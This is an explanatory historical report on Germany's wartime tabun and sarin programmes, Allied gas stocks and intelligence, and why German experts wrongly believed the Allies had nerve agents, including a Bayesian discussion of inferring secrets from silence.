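# Germany's mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents, and what it shows about deterrence under uncertainty

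## What nerve agents did Germany have during the war?

Nerve agents are chemical weapons that stop the body from switching off nerve signals. German chemists discovered the first two of military importance, tabun and sarin, shortly before the Second World War, and Germany was the only country to manufacture them during the war. It made thousands of tons of tabun but never used any in battle. The Allies had no nerve agents, but leading German experts, including Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical company IG Farben, believed that the Allies had them or could soon make them.

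Much of the written record is gone, so it is hard to establish how far that mistake explains German restraint. Schmaltz (2017) reports in *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* that military agencies and private companies systematically destroyed their chemical-weapons files from the autumn of 1944, and gave orders orally so as to leave no trace. Much of the surviving evidence is what captured officers and chemists told Allied interrogators. The weapons are better documented than the beliefs about them, though sources disagree on the figures.

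### How nerve agents act

A nerve makes a muscle contract, or a gland secrete, by releasing a small molecule, acetylcholine. An enzyme, acetylcholinesterase, then breaks the acetylcholine down so that the muscle or gland can rest and respond again. Each enzyme molecule breaks down about 15,000 acetylcholine molecules a second, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents* (Břízová and Pitschmann, 2023). A nerve agent disables the enzyme by bonding to its working part, so acetylcholine builds up and the signal does not stop. The victim's pupils shrink, the eyes and mouth run, the muscles twitch, the heart slows and seizures set in. Death generally comes from respiratory failure, because the poison acts on the breathing centre in the brain as well as on the nerves outside it (Meyer and Thippeswamy, 2025, *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative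 Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*).

The gases of the First World War worked differently from nerve agents, and most worked slowly. Phosgene damages the lungs, and a lethal dose takes between four and twenty-four hours to kill. Mustard gas burns the skin and eyes after a delay. In September 1939, according to the history of chemical warfare by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 1971), German engineers clearing a bridge at Jasło in Poland set off charges that sprayed them with mustard gas. They noticed an odd smell, carried on, crossed the bridge that afternoon, and fell ill only during the night. One or two died some days later.

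Inhaling a lethal dose of tabun or sarin kills in one to ten minutes. The few earlier gases that acted quickly, such as hydrogen cyanide, worked only in very large bombs. Mustard gas suited ordinary shells but acted slowly. Nerve agents acted quickly and were potent enough for shells, so SIPRI judges them far better suited to fast-moving land war than any earlier gas. They can also poison through the skin, though this may take an hour or more, and doses too small to kill still disable people.

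### From insecticide to weapon

Tabun and sarin are organophosphorus compounds, carbon compounds that contain phosphorus. Many insecticides are too, and a search for new insecticides led to both nerve agents. In 1934 IG Farben put the chemist Gerhard Schrader in charge of that search at its laboratories in Elberfeld, in western Germany. By 1935 he had begun working on organophosphorus compounds. An early one killed insects, and the firm patented it in Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. Some of its successors turned out to be extremely poisonous to mammals. Schrader first prepared one of these, later called tabun, on 23 December 1936. During the work, a spilled drop gave him narrowed pupils, a headache and trouble breathing, an accident that Meyer and Thippeswamy describe as part of the discovery.

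A 1935 decree required inventors to report anything of possible military significance to the Ministry of War, so in May 1937 a sample of tabun went to the chemical warfare section of the Army Weapons Office. The army saw its value at once and had the patent applications made secret. Foreign chemists could read about the early insecticide, whose British patent came out in 1938, but not about tabun. According to the Science History Institute's *Know Your World War I Chemical Weapons*, the name comes from the German word for "taboo", which is what army researchers called the substance.

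The same research also led Schrader to sarin, which was more toxic than tabun, and this discovery again went to the army. Most accounts date it to 1938, while SIPRI says only that it was made by 1939. In 1944, the Nobel laureate Richard Kuhn discovered a third agent, soman, while studying for the army how tabun and sarin affect the body. Soman was even more toxic, but it came too late for Germany to develop it as a weapon.

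Schrader seems to have had little to do with tabun or sarin after reporting them. He and members of the army section later said that the section, not IG Farben's laboratory, had turned the compounds into weapons. The section's organisation is known mainly from an Allied team that spent the spring of 1945 at the army's proving ground at Raubkammer, in northern Germany, questioning staff and going through the remaining papers. *Investigation of Chemical Warfare Installations in the Munsterlager Area, including Raubkammer*, by the team's leader, Mills, lists 143 people in the Berlin office, 450 in a laboratory at Spandau and 500 at Raubkammer, which had employed 800 at its peak.

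German researchers tested candidate poisons from their own work, the scientific literature, industry, the universities and intelligence reports. Initial animal trials eliminated about 99 percent of them. About one in a thousand remained after field trials, and problems with raw materials, manufacture or storage usually ruled out more than half of those. The researchers therefore knew how rarely a useful new agent turned up, which makes their readiness to believe that the Allies had made the same discovery more surprising. The work was also closely compartmented, so few people in Germany can have known about all of it. Staff at Spandau and Raubkammer learned only what their own tasks required, the air force heard of a new compound only at the last stage, and the army section could tell the SS nothing without special permission.

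### The works at Dyhernfurth

In 1939 the army set up a pilot plant to make tabun for its field tests. It also planned a full-scale plant at Dyhernfurth (now Brzeg Dolny, Poland), near Breslau in Silesia. Anorgana, a subsidiary of IG Farben, ran the Dyhernfurth plant.

Sources disagree about when production began at Dyhernfurth. Mills, whose chronology rests on interrogation, dates it to 1939. SIPRI says the plant operated from April 1942 until the beginning of 1945, and its list of German factories, which draws on the United States Strategic Bombing Survey of November 1945, also gives 1942. The later date is much more likely, because the army was still building a pilot plant in 1939. The 1939 date may well refer to that plant or to the decision to build the large one.

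If this date is right, Germany had almost no tabun for the first two and a half years of the war. That would be enough to explain why it used none in Poland, in France or in the invasion of the Soviet Union, whatever anyone believed about Allied weapons. A Soviet estimate that Germany had 20,000 to 30,000 tons in reserve when war broke out would also be wrong.

In all, Dyhernfurth made about 12,000 tons of tabun. Other estimates are similar. A French authority reported 13,500 tons found in occupied Germany, and a British one put the amount in filled weapons at 12,000 to 15,000 tons. The plant could make 1,000 tons a month, but over some 33 months it averaged little more than a third of that. Tabun went into artillery shells and aircraft bombs. The stock was large, but most of Germany's gas was still of older kinds. SIPRI reports Western estimates of roughly 50,000 to 60,000 tons for total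 German gas production, of which tabun would be about a fifth.

Prisoners from two subcamps of the Gross-Rosen concentration camp did much of the dangerous work at the plant. According to WW2 Aerial Recon Studies' *The Dyhernfurth Chemical Weapons Plant, Poland*, inmates in the first camp filled bombs and shells with tabun, and the second, larger camp opened in 1943, when the plant expanded. 45 Aid, a charity that commemorates child survivors of the Holocaust, says the inmates were Poles, Jews and Soviet prisoners of war, and that the camp authorities marked them with the letters RU, for *Rückkehr unerwünscht* ("return undesirable"). Hunger, hard labour and exposure to the chemicals killed a great many of them, especially in the second camp, where the Jewish prisoners were held.

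The charity adds that the Germans experimented on prisoners there with nerve agents. Schmaltz found rumours of this but no source to confirm them. He regards it as beyond doubt that inmates worked in the production and filling stations with inadequate protection and suffered severe damage to their health, and that even German workers died in accidents. One survivor, Tadeusz Karol, testified that he had to enter the filling station without protective gear to check for tabun contamination. He collapsed, and an injection of atropine, a drug that counters part of the poisoning, saved his life. Many others exposed to lethal doses got no treatment, according to the Science History Institute.

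On 24 January 1945, as the Red Army approached, guards marched the prisoners who could still walk to the main camp. Many died of cold and hunger on the way. In early February, with Soviet troops already in the town, German soldiers staged a raid to destroy the tabun left behind. The Soviets captured the works itself.

### Sarin and the plant at Falkenhagen

Sarin was the better weapon, but Germany had hardly any of it. SIPRI puts the total at about 500 kilograms and notes that some authorities say 10 tons. Břízová and Pitschmann give 60 tons. The accounts don't explain why the highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, but even 60 tons would be only half of one per cent of the tabun stock. When this report discusses what Germany could have used in battle, "nerve agent" therefore means tabun.

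The army had trouble finding a workable way to manufacture sarin, and construction of a large plant began only in September 1943, at Falkenhagen near the Oder, south-east of Berlin. The plant was meant to produce 500 tons a month according to SIPRI, or 300 according to Mills. Mills estimated that it was about a quarter complete in 1945. Work crews dismantled much of it in January and February 1945 and moved it away from the Soviet advance. Dyhernfurth was to add 100 tons a month from mid-1945, but the war in Europe ended first.

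A quarrel among IG Farben, the army and the SS over who should control the sarin plant added to the delay caused by lack of time. The plant also ranked below a neighbouring works for N-Stoff, a chemical that sets fire to materials such as asphalt and cloth. All three armed services had rejected N-Stoff by the autumn of 1944, but the SS went on to make some 22 tons of it, for a purpose nobody has established. The sarin plant's treatment suggests that sarin was no one's urgent priority, since a leadership set on waging war with nerve agents would be unlikely to treat its most powerful one this way. The evidence is weak, however, because the German war economy was often similarly muddled in matters its leaders cared about a great deal.

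### What there is to explain

Germany and Britain had both ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of poison gas in war. Germany ratified it without conditions, while Britain reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Governments widely read the Protocol as a ban on first use only, and it set no limit on how much gas they could make or store.

At the outbreak of war, Hitler declared that Germany would observe the Geneva Protocol as long as its enemies did. Such promises had not been reliable. Italy, a signatory, had dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified the Protocol, was using gas almost routinely in China. Ethiopia and China had little or no means of retaliating.

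The German government had no scruples about gas as such. It murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, with gas in its camps, using carbon monoxide and Zyklon B, a pesticide that releases hydrogen cyanide. BASF's *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B*, an account by one of IG Farben's successor companies, puts the victims of Zyklon B alone at far more than one million. SIPRI also relays a Soviet account that German troops in the Crimea pumped gas into quarries near Kerch in May 1942, where soldiers and civilians had taken shelter. The account reports more than 3,000 bodies. General Herman Ochsner, the wartime commander of the German chemical troops, maintained that orders specifically prohibited this. If the Soviet account is true, Germany again used gas against people who could not retaliate.

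The restraint in question applied only to battle against enemies who had gas of their own and the means to deliver it, and for nerve agents only to the last three years of the war. During those years the Allies secretly studied organophosphorus compounds, including DFP, a less toxic relative of sarin, but they never found tabun or sarin themselves. Germany did not use its nerve agents, and did not know that no enemy could have replied in kind.

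## What did the Allies have, and what did they know?

The Allies had no nerve agents, but they had large stocks of other gas. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain together held more than twice as much as Germany. A German commander who expected heavy retaliation was right about its scale but wrong to think it would include nerve agents, though the secret Allied work on DFP gave that belief some basis.

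### Allied stocks of older gases

SIPRI gathered estimates of how much poison gas four of the warring countries held. The figures exclude the weight of the shells and bombs.

| Country | Wartime total (tons) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | Official history of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service |
| Germany | 70,000 | Evaluation by the Service's intelligence division |
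| Britain | about 35,000 | Calculation from weapons that Britain dumped after the war |
| Japan | 7,500 | US Army evaluation of 1946 |

The Allied gas was mainly mustard and phosgene, and most of it came late. The United States had only 642 short tons of mustard in June 1940 and 1,250 in May 1942. SIPRI doubles these figures to allow for other agents. Britain's early stock was about 1,500 tons of mustard and perhaps 500 tons of phosgene and irritants. Germany had much more than either country when the war began.

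The British total is the least direct of the four because SIPRI worked backwards from disposal records. These show that Britain sank about 100,000 tons of chemical weapons off Scotland between 1945 and 1948, and another 8,000 tons of mustard and phosgene weapons in 1956 and 1957. Weapons of that weight would have held around 35,000 tons of gas. The calculation assumes that everything sunk off Scotland was British, so if some of it was captured German material, the true figure is lower. Estimates for Germany vary. The Strategic Bombing Survey gave 62,000 tons, possibly before all the data were in, and a Soviet commentary gave 250,000. Only the Soviet figure, which is far above every other estimate, would put Germany ahead of the Western Allies.

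The Soviet Union is missing from the table because no output figures are available. German intelligence believed that Soviet factories made at least 8,000 tons a month. At that rate, they would have produced more in a year than Germany accumulated in the whole war. Some of the German fear of Soviet gas was based on weapons that German troops had captured, including phosgene bombs, small bombs filled with blister agents, and several kinds of aircraft spray tank. One type of spray tank held hydrogen cyanide, and a low-flying aircraft could reportedly use it to produce a concentration high enough to get through German gas masks.

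These were all known poisons. The Germans did tell the Japanese that the Soviet Union had developed two new agents, dichloroformoxime and a nitrogen mustard, but neither is a nerve agent. There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union had a nerve agent before it captured Dyhernfurth, though what the Soviets had is still the least certain part of this account. Soviet officials shared very little about gas even with their allies, so London and Washington probably knew little more about the Soviet program than Berlin did.

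### Secret work on DFP

Chemists had been making organophosphorus compounds for nearly a century before the war. According to *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use*, two chemists in a Paris laboratory, Moschnin and de Clermont, made one called TEPP in 1854. TEPP blocks cholinesterase, as nerve agents do, but it was in the open literature for more than eighty years before German scientists discovered how poisonous it was, around 1940. Chemists could therefore know about such a compound without recognizing it as a potential weapon.

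In 1932 Willy Lange and Gerda von Krueger, working in Berlin, published a paper that came much closer to revealing the danger. They had made some simple compounds in which phosphorus is bonded to fluorine, as it is in sarin. Within minutes of breathing a little of the vapour, they felt pressure in the throat and became short of breath. Later their minds clouded and light hurt their eyes. They reported these symptoms four years before Schrader made tabun, in an ordinary chemistry journal that any chemist in Britain or America could read.

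Early in the war, the Cambridge chemist Bernard Saunders and his colleague Hamilton McCombie followed up the Berlin paper while looking for toxic compounds for the British government. Their most important result was DFP, which Meyer and Thippeswamy credit to Saunders, who first described it in 1941. The Cambridge group breathed small amounts of these compounds as vapour and found that their pupils shrank and stayed small for days. Physiologists working with them traced the effect to cholinesterase. The British therefore understood roughly how a nerve agent works, although they had never seen a military one. The work stayed secret until Saunders and McCombie published an account in 1946.

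DFP can disable or kill, but it is much weaker than the German agents. In animal tests it is several times less toxic than tabun and ten or more times less toxic than sarin, though the ratios depend on the species and the route of exposure. It is also less volatile than sarin, so less of it evaporates for people to breathe.

American laboratories also studied DFP and related compounds during the war, but neither country made DFP a main weapon. This was probably because the Allies already had factories for phosgene and mustard, and DFP was not deadly enough to justify building new ones. Britain also had enough gas for its purposes. SIPRI records that British output fell off in the spring of 1942 and that the government cut it back at the beginning of 1944. SIPRI judges that preparing to start a gas war would have been a very low priority for British industry in those years, even if there had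 been capacity to spare.

The Allies did not have tabun or sarin, but they were secretly investigating poisonous organophosphorus compounds, so any German expert who suspected such research was right about that.

The claim that the Allies could soon make nerve agents is harder to judge. Cambridge had a close relative of sarin by 1941, and one captured shell might have shown the chemists there what to make. But Germany took more than five years to get from the first tabun to production at Dyhernfurth, and it never finished its sarin plant. With more industry and a captured sample to work from, the Allies might well have been quicker. Still, even enlarging an existing gas factory took many months, so they could hardly have started producing nerve agents in less than a year.

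### Allied doubts about a German nerve gas

The Allies made the opposite mistake about Germany, with less excuse, because they had some warning. Before the war, opponents of the Nazi government spread many rumours that IG Farben was doing extensive gas research for the army. Kirby, in *Nerve Gas*, writes that the US Chemical Warfare Service may have known of German interest in nerve agents as early as 1941. If so, the knowledge was probably vague, and interest alone would not have shown that Germany had such weapons.

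In June 1942, about two months after Dyhernfurth probably began production, American intelligence officers published a short notice in the army bulletin *Tactical and Technical Trends*. The U.S. War Department's *Nerve Gas* (1942) relayed unconfirmed reports that the Germans had used a "nerve gas" in Russia. The Chemical Warfare Service commented that American chemists knew of no agent with the reported characteristics "which it is practicable to make", but that investigations would continue because the rumours were so persistent.

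In this notice, the Service doubted the rumours without dismissing them, and part of its doubt was sound. Germany used no nerve agent in Russia, so the reports were false. They may have grown out of some other event, such as the reported gassing near Kerch the month before, though that is only a guess. But the Service's reasoning was weak, because it treated the limits of American chemistry as evidence about German chemistry. Saunders had by then made a compound that acted on the nerves, though it was comparatively weak.

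Nine months later, *Gas Warfare* (1943), an article in the U.S. War Department's *Intelligence Bulletin*, told soldiers that German agents "do not differ materially from those available to the other Powers". It sorted these agents into blister gases, lung irritants, tear gases and irritant smokes. Tabun belongs to none of these classes, and Germany had been making it at Dyhernfurth for almost a year.

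The same article describes in detail German gas masks, decontamination trucks, special ploughs for clearing paths through poisoned ground, and a new six-barrelled rocket launcher. The contrast probably reflects what the Allies could obtain. German soldiers carried their protective equipment into battle, where the Allies could capture it. Mills found in 1945 that the Allies already knew much about German gas defences from captured equipment and papers, especially since the Normandy landings. Germany never fired tabun, so Allied troops had no unexploded shells or casualties to examine. But the article is weak evidence of what the best-informed officers thought, because an army does not put its most secret intelligence into a bulletin for the troops.

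Allied intelligence suspected Germany of making a new gas, but looked for one of a familiar type. *New Type of German Vesicant Reported*, in Tactical and Technical Trends, relayed a report from London of growing evidence for a German blister agent other than mustard and lewisite (an arsenic compound). One centre of manufacture was thought to be in Poland. Nothing in the report points to tabun, and the tabun works at Dyhernfurth lay in what was then German Silesia. If the report did stem from garbled news of that plant, someone had assumed that the new gas was a blister agent.

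The clearest warning came in May 1943, when British forces in Tunisia captured a German chemist who had worked at the army's gas laboratory in Spandau. He described a colourless, almost odourless poison that attacked the nerves, shrank the pupils to pinpoints and made breathing difficult. The description fits tabun, and Mills's chronology lists experiments with tabun at Spandau from 1938. British specialists nevertheless gave the report little credence.

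Some of their caution is understandable, because they had only one prisoner's word and no sample to test. The German programme was also compartmented, and Mills later found that all but the most senior Germans knew much less about gas warfare in general than British or American officers of similar rank. Even a truthful chemist from Spandau would therefore have had large gaps in his story, which would have made him seem less reliable than he was.

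But the British had an unusually good way to check it. The Cambridge group had seen the same pinpoint pupils in themselves after breathing the vapours of DFP and similar compounds. Perhaps British secrecy kept anyone from comparing the two pieces of information. Or perhaps the specialists did compare them, but could not believe that German chemists had got so much further in the same line of research. The second explanation would fit the 1942 comment in which the American Chemical Warfare Service reasoned the same way.

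It would also make the two mistakes very similar. German experts had found nerve agents and assumed that capable chemists elsewhere must have found them too, but the Allies had none. Allied experts had looked at the same family of compounds, found nothing worth manufacturing, and doubted that anyone else had, although Germany already had nerve agents. Each side assumed that its rival had done or thought the same as it had, a habit intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging.

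The Americans badly overrated Japan's capacity for gas warfare, so general complacency about enemy gas does not explain the Allied mistake. SIPRI concludes that Japan was never able to do the British or Americans severe damage with chemical weapons. Its stock was about an eighteenth the size of the American one, and it had neglected protection for its own civilians. Yet as late as July 1945 the Americans thought Japan could start gas warfare on a large scale. They found it easier to imagine an enemy with a large stock of mustard gas than one with a gas they had not invented.

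The preparations for Normandy show the same limit. Allied planners had worked since 1942 on protecting the landings against gas, and the assault troops carried gas masks and wore clothing treated against blister agents. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces, recalled his relief that D-Day had ended "without a whiff of mustard". By September 1944 the armies had withdrawn some of their gas defences from forward areas and turned plants for treating protective clothing into laundries. They went back on alert when they reached the German border. Throughout those months Germany had thousands of tons of tabun, and the Allied troops had no treatment prepared for it.

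### The discovery of tabun in 1945

British forces found German stocks of nerve agent in April 1945. According to the journalist Rob Evans, scientists at Porton Down, Britain's chemical warfare establishment, tested the new gas on groups of human subjects within two weeks, before they knew what the compound was or how it harmed the body. They probably would not have gone ahead so quickly had they understood it. Evans was writing about half a century later, when an inquest was reopening into the death of a young airman in a later British nerve gas test, so his timing should be treated with some care. He also says that the find transformed Porton at once and pushed its work on mustard gas into the background. This is consistent with the scientists' early ignorance if they saw quickly that the gas was new but took longer to learn how dangerous it was.

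Mills's team of nineteen, about half of them from Porton, reached Raubkammer on 23 April. A Canadian mobile laboratory helped them work out what the captured shells and bombs contained and what the markings meant. Nearly all the German staff cooperated. By early June the team could set out the history of tabun and sarin from their discovery onwards, including the plans for the unfinished sarin plant.

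Even then the team had little information on how toxic the new compounds were or how much Germany had made. The most important recent papers were gone, and investigators had not yet found several of the people who could have supplied the missing information. Allied specialists therefore got their first coherent account of the German nerve agents at about the time the war in Europe ended, mostly by questioning the men who had developed them.

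American forces alone captured more than 100,000 tons of German chemical munitions of all kinds. They destroyed or sank well over half, shipped about 30,000 tons out of Germany and sold some of the rest for scrap. Britain kept a large number of tabun bombs after the war and sank the last 13,000 tons of them in 1955 and 1956.

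## Why did German experts think the Allies had nerve agents too?

According to later accounts, German experts inferred that the Allies had nerve agents from indirect signs: gaps in American publications, a well-known school of chemists in Russia, old papers and patents, and the filters of captured gas masks. They also seem to have assumed that good chemists elsewhere could make the same discoveries as German chemists.

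The evidence that German experts believed this is weaker than the frequent repetition of the claim suggests. SIPRI writes that Germany "could not believe" the Allies lacked nerve gases, and cites the US Army's official history of its Chemical Warfare Service, but names no German who thought so. Of the experts' reasons, Ambros's are the best known, and they come from accounts given after the war. For most of the signs, later writers say that "the Germans" drew a conclusion, but not who drew it or when.

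### The DDT story

According to the best-known explanation, American publications stopped mentioning insecticide research during the war. Tabun had come out of a search for insecticides, so the Germans took the silence to mean that the Americans had found nerve agents too. The Americans were actually concealing DDT, an insecticide that kills the lice that spread typhus. Unlike tabun, DDT contains no phosphorus and does not block acetylcholinesterase. If this explanation is true, the Germans correctly inferred that the Americans were hiding something of military value but misidentified it.

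SIPRI says this story "has often been quoted", which is evidence of its popularity more than its truth. Its source is Frederic Brown's 1968 study of American gas policy from 1919 to 1945, which appeared about 25 years after the events.

The dates fit poorly too. Geigy, the Swiss company that developed DDT, wrote in its 1944 account *Now It Can Be Told* that it had informed the American military attaché in Berne in August 1942 that DDT worked extremely well against lice. If that was how American officials first heard of DDT, they could not have begun hiding it any earlier. Ambros briefed Hitler nine months later, in May 1943. Journals take months to print a paper, and American issues probably reached wartime Germany slowly, so a German reader would have had very little time to notice a gap. Secrecy about DDT may have strengthened a belief that experts already held, but it probably did not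 start it.

DDT was also an odd thing to hide from Germany, because German chemists had a fair chance of hearing about it and guessing what the Americans were keeping secret. DDT came from Basel, on the German border, and a Swiss federal research station had tested it against the potato beetle.

Later versions of the story refer to phosphorus compounds instead of insecticides in general. In Newswise's *D Day What Might Have Been*, Ambros tells Hitler that Allied scientific literature has not mentioned "phosphorus insecticide chemistry" since 1939. Secrecy about DDT could not have caused that gap, because DDT is not a phosphorus compound and the secrecy began three years after the gap supposedly did. Newswise attributes the remark to the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. But HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*, which also relies on Speer's memoirs, quotes Ambros as talking only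 about early publication and patents. In another version, copied into an online forum thread called *U.S. Military Taught Officers*, the nerve agents themselves are missing from Allied journals.

Popular histories have helped make the general belief well known. The Times (1982), reviewing Robert Harris and Jeremy Paxman's history of chemical and biological warfare, attributed Hitler's failure to use nerve gas mainly to the mistaken belief that the Allies must have discovered it too. The website *World War II air campaign* credits Jonathan Tucker, whose history *War of Nerves* came out in 2006, with the claim that German intelligence thought both the United States and the Soviet Union had developed similar weapons. Neither passage mentions missing papers. It is unclear how phosphorus got into the story. Writers who knew that tabun came from phosphorus insecticides may have taken "insecticide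 work" to mean those compounds.

None of these accounts cites a wartime German document that records a gap in either kind of paper. That proves little, since the Germans had destroyed their most important recent documents before Mills's team reached Raubkammer. The story is plausible, because the army's gas section read scientific literature and patents for ideas for new compounds. But both the phosphorus and DDT versions remain unconfirmed.

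The phosphorus version, if true, would make the German reasoning look better, because the Allies really were hiding work of that kind. Britain kept its research on DFP secret throughout the war. *History of Organophosphorus Compounds* (Boczkowski, Popiel and colleagues, 2025) reports that US government chemists began extensive research on war gases in 1941 and tested about 200 substances, including phosphorus compounds.

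### Arbuzov's school at Kazan

SIPRI reports that the Germans felt the Soviet Union must have developed nerve gas because it had a long-established school of organophosphorus chemistry, founded by Alexander Arbuzov at Kazan, on the Volga. German chemists had a particular reason to respect this school, since they used Arbuzov's chemistry in one of their own processes for making sarin. SIPRI gives no source for the Germans' reasoning, though it fits their wider fear of Soviet gas.

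This inference may have been the Germans' most accurate. Boczkowski and colleagues write that Martin Kabachnik, a Soviet chemist who had worked with Arbuzov, made sarin independently of the Germans in 1944 and received a Stalin Prize for it in 1946. If so, a chemist of the kind the Germans had in mind made a nerve agent before the Red Army reached Dyhernfurth, and it isn't quite true that the Allies had none.

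The date may be wrong, because the prize came after the Soviets had captured the German plant, when the state had an interest in presenting the achievement as its own. Even if the date is right, making a compound in a laboratory does not show an ability to fill shells with it, and nothing indicates that the Soviet Union manufactured sarin during the war. A synthesis in 1944 also could not have justified a German belief in 1943.

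The Kazan school was good evidence that Soviet chemists could make a nerve agent once they knew which compounds to look for, but weaker evidence that they had looked for them. Schrader had found tabun only because he was searching for insecticides.

### Old papers and patents

Anyone with a good chemistry library could have found compounds closely related to the German agents. In 1898 Schall, a doctoral student working under the German chemist Michaelis, made a compound very similar to tabun but misidentified its structure. Michaelis corrected the mistake in a 1903 article. The 1932 Berlin paper described the effects of breathing related compounds, and IG Farben patented Schrader's early insecticide in Britain and the United States. A German expert could reasonably conclude that foreign chemists had the starting points they needed, and Ambros made a similar argument to Hitler.

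This argument had some force, since the Cambridge work on DFP followed from the 1932 paper. But Schall's compound shows the argument's weakness. Neither Schall nor Michaelis reported that the compound was poisonous. Boczkowski and colleagues suggest that the two men may have made too small an amount to notice its toxicity, or that it was less toxic than tabun. For the next thirty years, other chemists could read about this relative of tabun without learning that it might be dangerous.

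A German chemist in 1943 knew what tabun did, so he would have noticed a related compound in the same old journal article at once, while a British or American reader would have seen it as one substance among many. The Germans may well have overestimated how much the old literature revealed because they could no longer read it without knowing what nerve agents did.

### Captured gas masks

A gas mask filters air through charcoal, which holds many poisons on its surface. Plain charcoal holds hydrogen cyanide poorly, so chemists treat the charcoal with substances that react with the gas. The Germans found unfamiliar treatments in captured Allied masks. According to SIPRI, the Allies were preoccupied with hydrogen cyanide, but the Germans thought the Allies were interested in a new class of agent unknown to Germany.

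That is a different mistake from thinking that the Allies had tabun. The masks could have made German experts more nervous about Allied chemistry in general, and perhaps more willing to believe the Allies had made any given discovery, but they were not evidence of a nerve agent, least of all one that Germany already knew.

It is surprising that German specialists missed the simpler explanation for the Allies' treated charcoal, since they were worried about hydrogen cyanide too. Mills found that fear of this gas and a related one, cyanogen chloride, had greatly influenced the design of German filters. German factories made about 8 million filter canisters of a new type to protect against hydrogen cyanide. Mills's team heard one opinion that the canister had been a mistake, because it unbalanced the mask and gave more protection than anyone needed. In 1942 German researchers also gave more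 attention to trials with the two gases because an enemy might drop them in large quantities from the air. The people who examined captured masks may not have known about this work, because the army divided up its research so strictly.

Allied specialists faced a similar puzzle. *German Chemical Warfare and Smoke* describes an examination of German masks in which two canisters had an unusual filling, with a layer of charcoal treated with copper and iron. A new filling shows that an enemy wants better protection against some gas, but not whether he plans to use it himself or expects someone else to.

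Masks were especially poor evidence about nerve agents. In July 1945 a newspaper report, *German Poison Gas*, quoted the chief German chemical officer as saying that British masks could cope with every gas Germany had. If he was right, ordinary British masks already kept out tabun vapour, and the British would not have needed a new filter to prepare for nerve gas. A German who found a new filter would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the British had nerve agents.

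### Mirror-imaging

The arguments from Kazan and from the old literature depended on the assumption that foreign chemists would do what German chemists had done. This mirror-imaging wasn't foolish, because scientists working separately often make the same discovery, and the Cambridge group had come close to the German one.

The Treaty of Versailles severely restricted German work on chemical weapons after the First World War. SIPRI, drawing on Brown, reports that the German military therefore thought it was many years behind its enemies in developing them, and hoped to compensate for lower quality by producing more. This belief would have made it easier for German experts to assume that the Allies had already discovered nerve agents.

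Germany's own secrecy must have made Allied silence look suspicious. The army had hidden the tabun patents as soon as it saw what the compound could do. To anyone who knew this, a subject disappearing from American journals would have looked like a sign that the Americans were hiding a similar discovery.

The Germans seem to have underestimated how hard it is to recognize a chemical as a weapon. They imagined that skilled Allied specialists would find nerve agents unaided and see their value at once. Schall made a relative of tabun without seeing its importance. Even after Allied experts captured tabun in April 1945, many of them thought rather little of it, and SIPRI writes that they recognized the importance of nerve gases only when they discovered the German work on sarin.

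Germany also had some evidence that other countries had not made the discovery. Mills's chronology shows that the army's gas specialists investigated material from Czechoslovakia and Poland in 1939 and from France in 1940. If they had found a nerve agent there, the men Mills questioned would probably have mentioned it. France had been Britain's ally and had a serious chemical industry. Failing to find a nerve agent in captured French material should have made the Germans somewhat less sure that every capable country had one, but there is no sign that it did.

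### How much can silence prove?

Concluding that a rival is hiding something because it has stopped publishing is an inference from silence. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows when such an inference is strong. Let W mean that the Allies have the weapon and S that their journals are silent. Then:

P(W given S) = P(S given W) × P(W) ÷ [P(S given W) × P(W) + P(S given not W) × P(not W)]

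P(W) is how likely the expert thought the weapon was before he noticed the silence, and P(W given S) is how likely he should think it is afterwards. P(W given S) depends on how likely the silence would be if there were no weapon.

Suppose an expert starts by thinking there is a 0.5 chance that the Allies have nerve agents. He puts the chance of silence on the subject at 0.9 if they have them, because they would very probably censor it, and at 0.1 if they don't. When he finds silence, his estimate that they have nerve agents rises from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), which is 0.9.

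But the United States was at war, and the journals could have gone silent because of general censorship, a different secret such as DDT, or the departure of chemists for military work. If the chance of silence without the weapon was 0.6, he should have put the odds that the weapon existed at 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6, only slightly higher than before he considered the gap in the journals.

These numbers are invented, and there is no sign that any German expert made such a calculation. But they help separate the effect of the silence from the effect of mirror-imaging, which makes an expert more confident from the start that the Allies had nerve agents.

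| Belief before the silence | Belief afterwards, if silence without the weapon is unlikely (0.1) | Belief afterwards, if silence without the weapon is common (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

An expert who starts at 0.8 because he assumes that foreign chemists can match German ones will end at 0.86 even if the silence is weak evidence. He was nearly as confident before he considered the silence. He might still remember it as his reason, since a gap in the journals sounds more like evidence than a feeling that others must have made the same discovery. That could be how the DDT story became so prominent, if German experts did tell it after the war.

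Adding the other signs together could also mislead. Suppose the silence, the Kazan school, the old papers and the masks were each one and a half times as likely if the Allies had nerve agents as if they did not. Four independent signs would then raise the estimated probability that the Allies had them from 0.5 to 0.84. But Kazan and the old papers both supported the same point, that foreign chemists were capable of the discovery, and the masks were evidence of some other gas. If that leaves two independent signs, the probability should rise only to 0.69.

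A careful expert would also have considered the lack of direct evidence. Suppose Germany had a 30 per cent chance of finding some trace of Allied nerve agents by 1943 if they existed, such as a prisoner's testimony or a captured shell. None of the accounts mentions such a trace. Finding nothing would lower the expert's estimate from 0.6 to about 0.51, almost where it began.

### Flyorov's letter to Stalin

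An inference from silence can also be right. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a Red Army officer, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. According to Scientific Russia's biography *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet nuclear research and build an atomic bomb. The United States did have such a project, and American physicists had been withholding papers on fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, since 1940.

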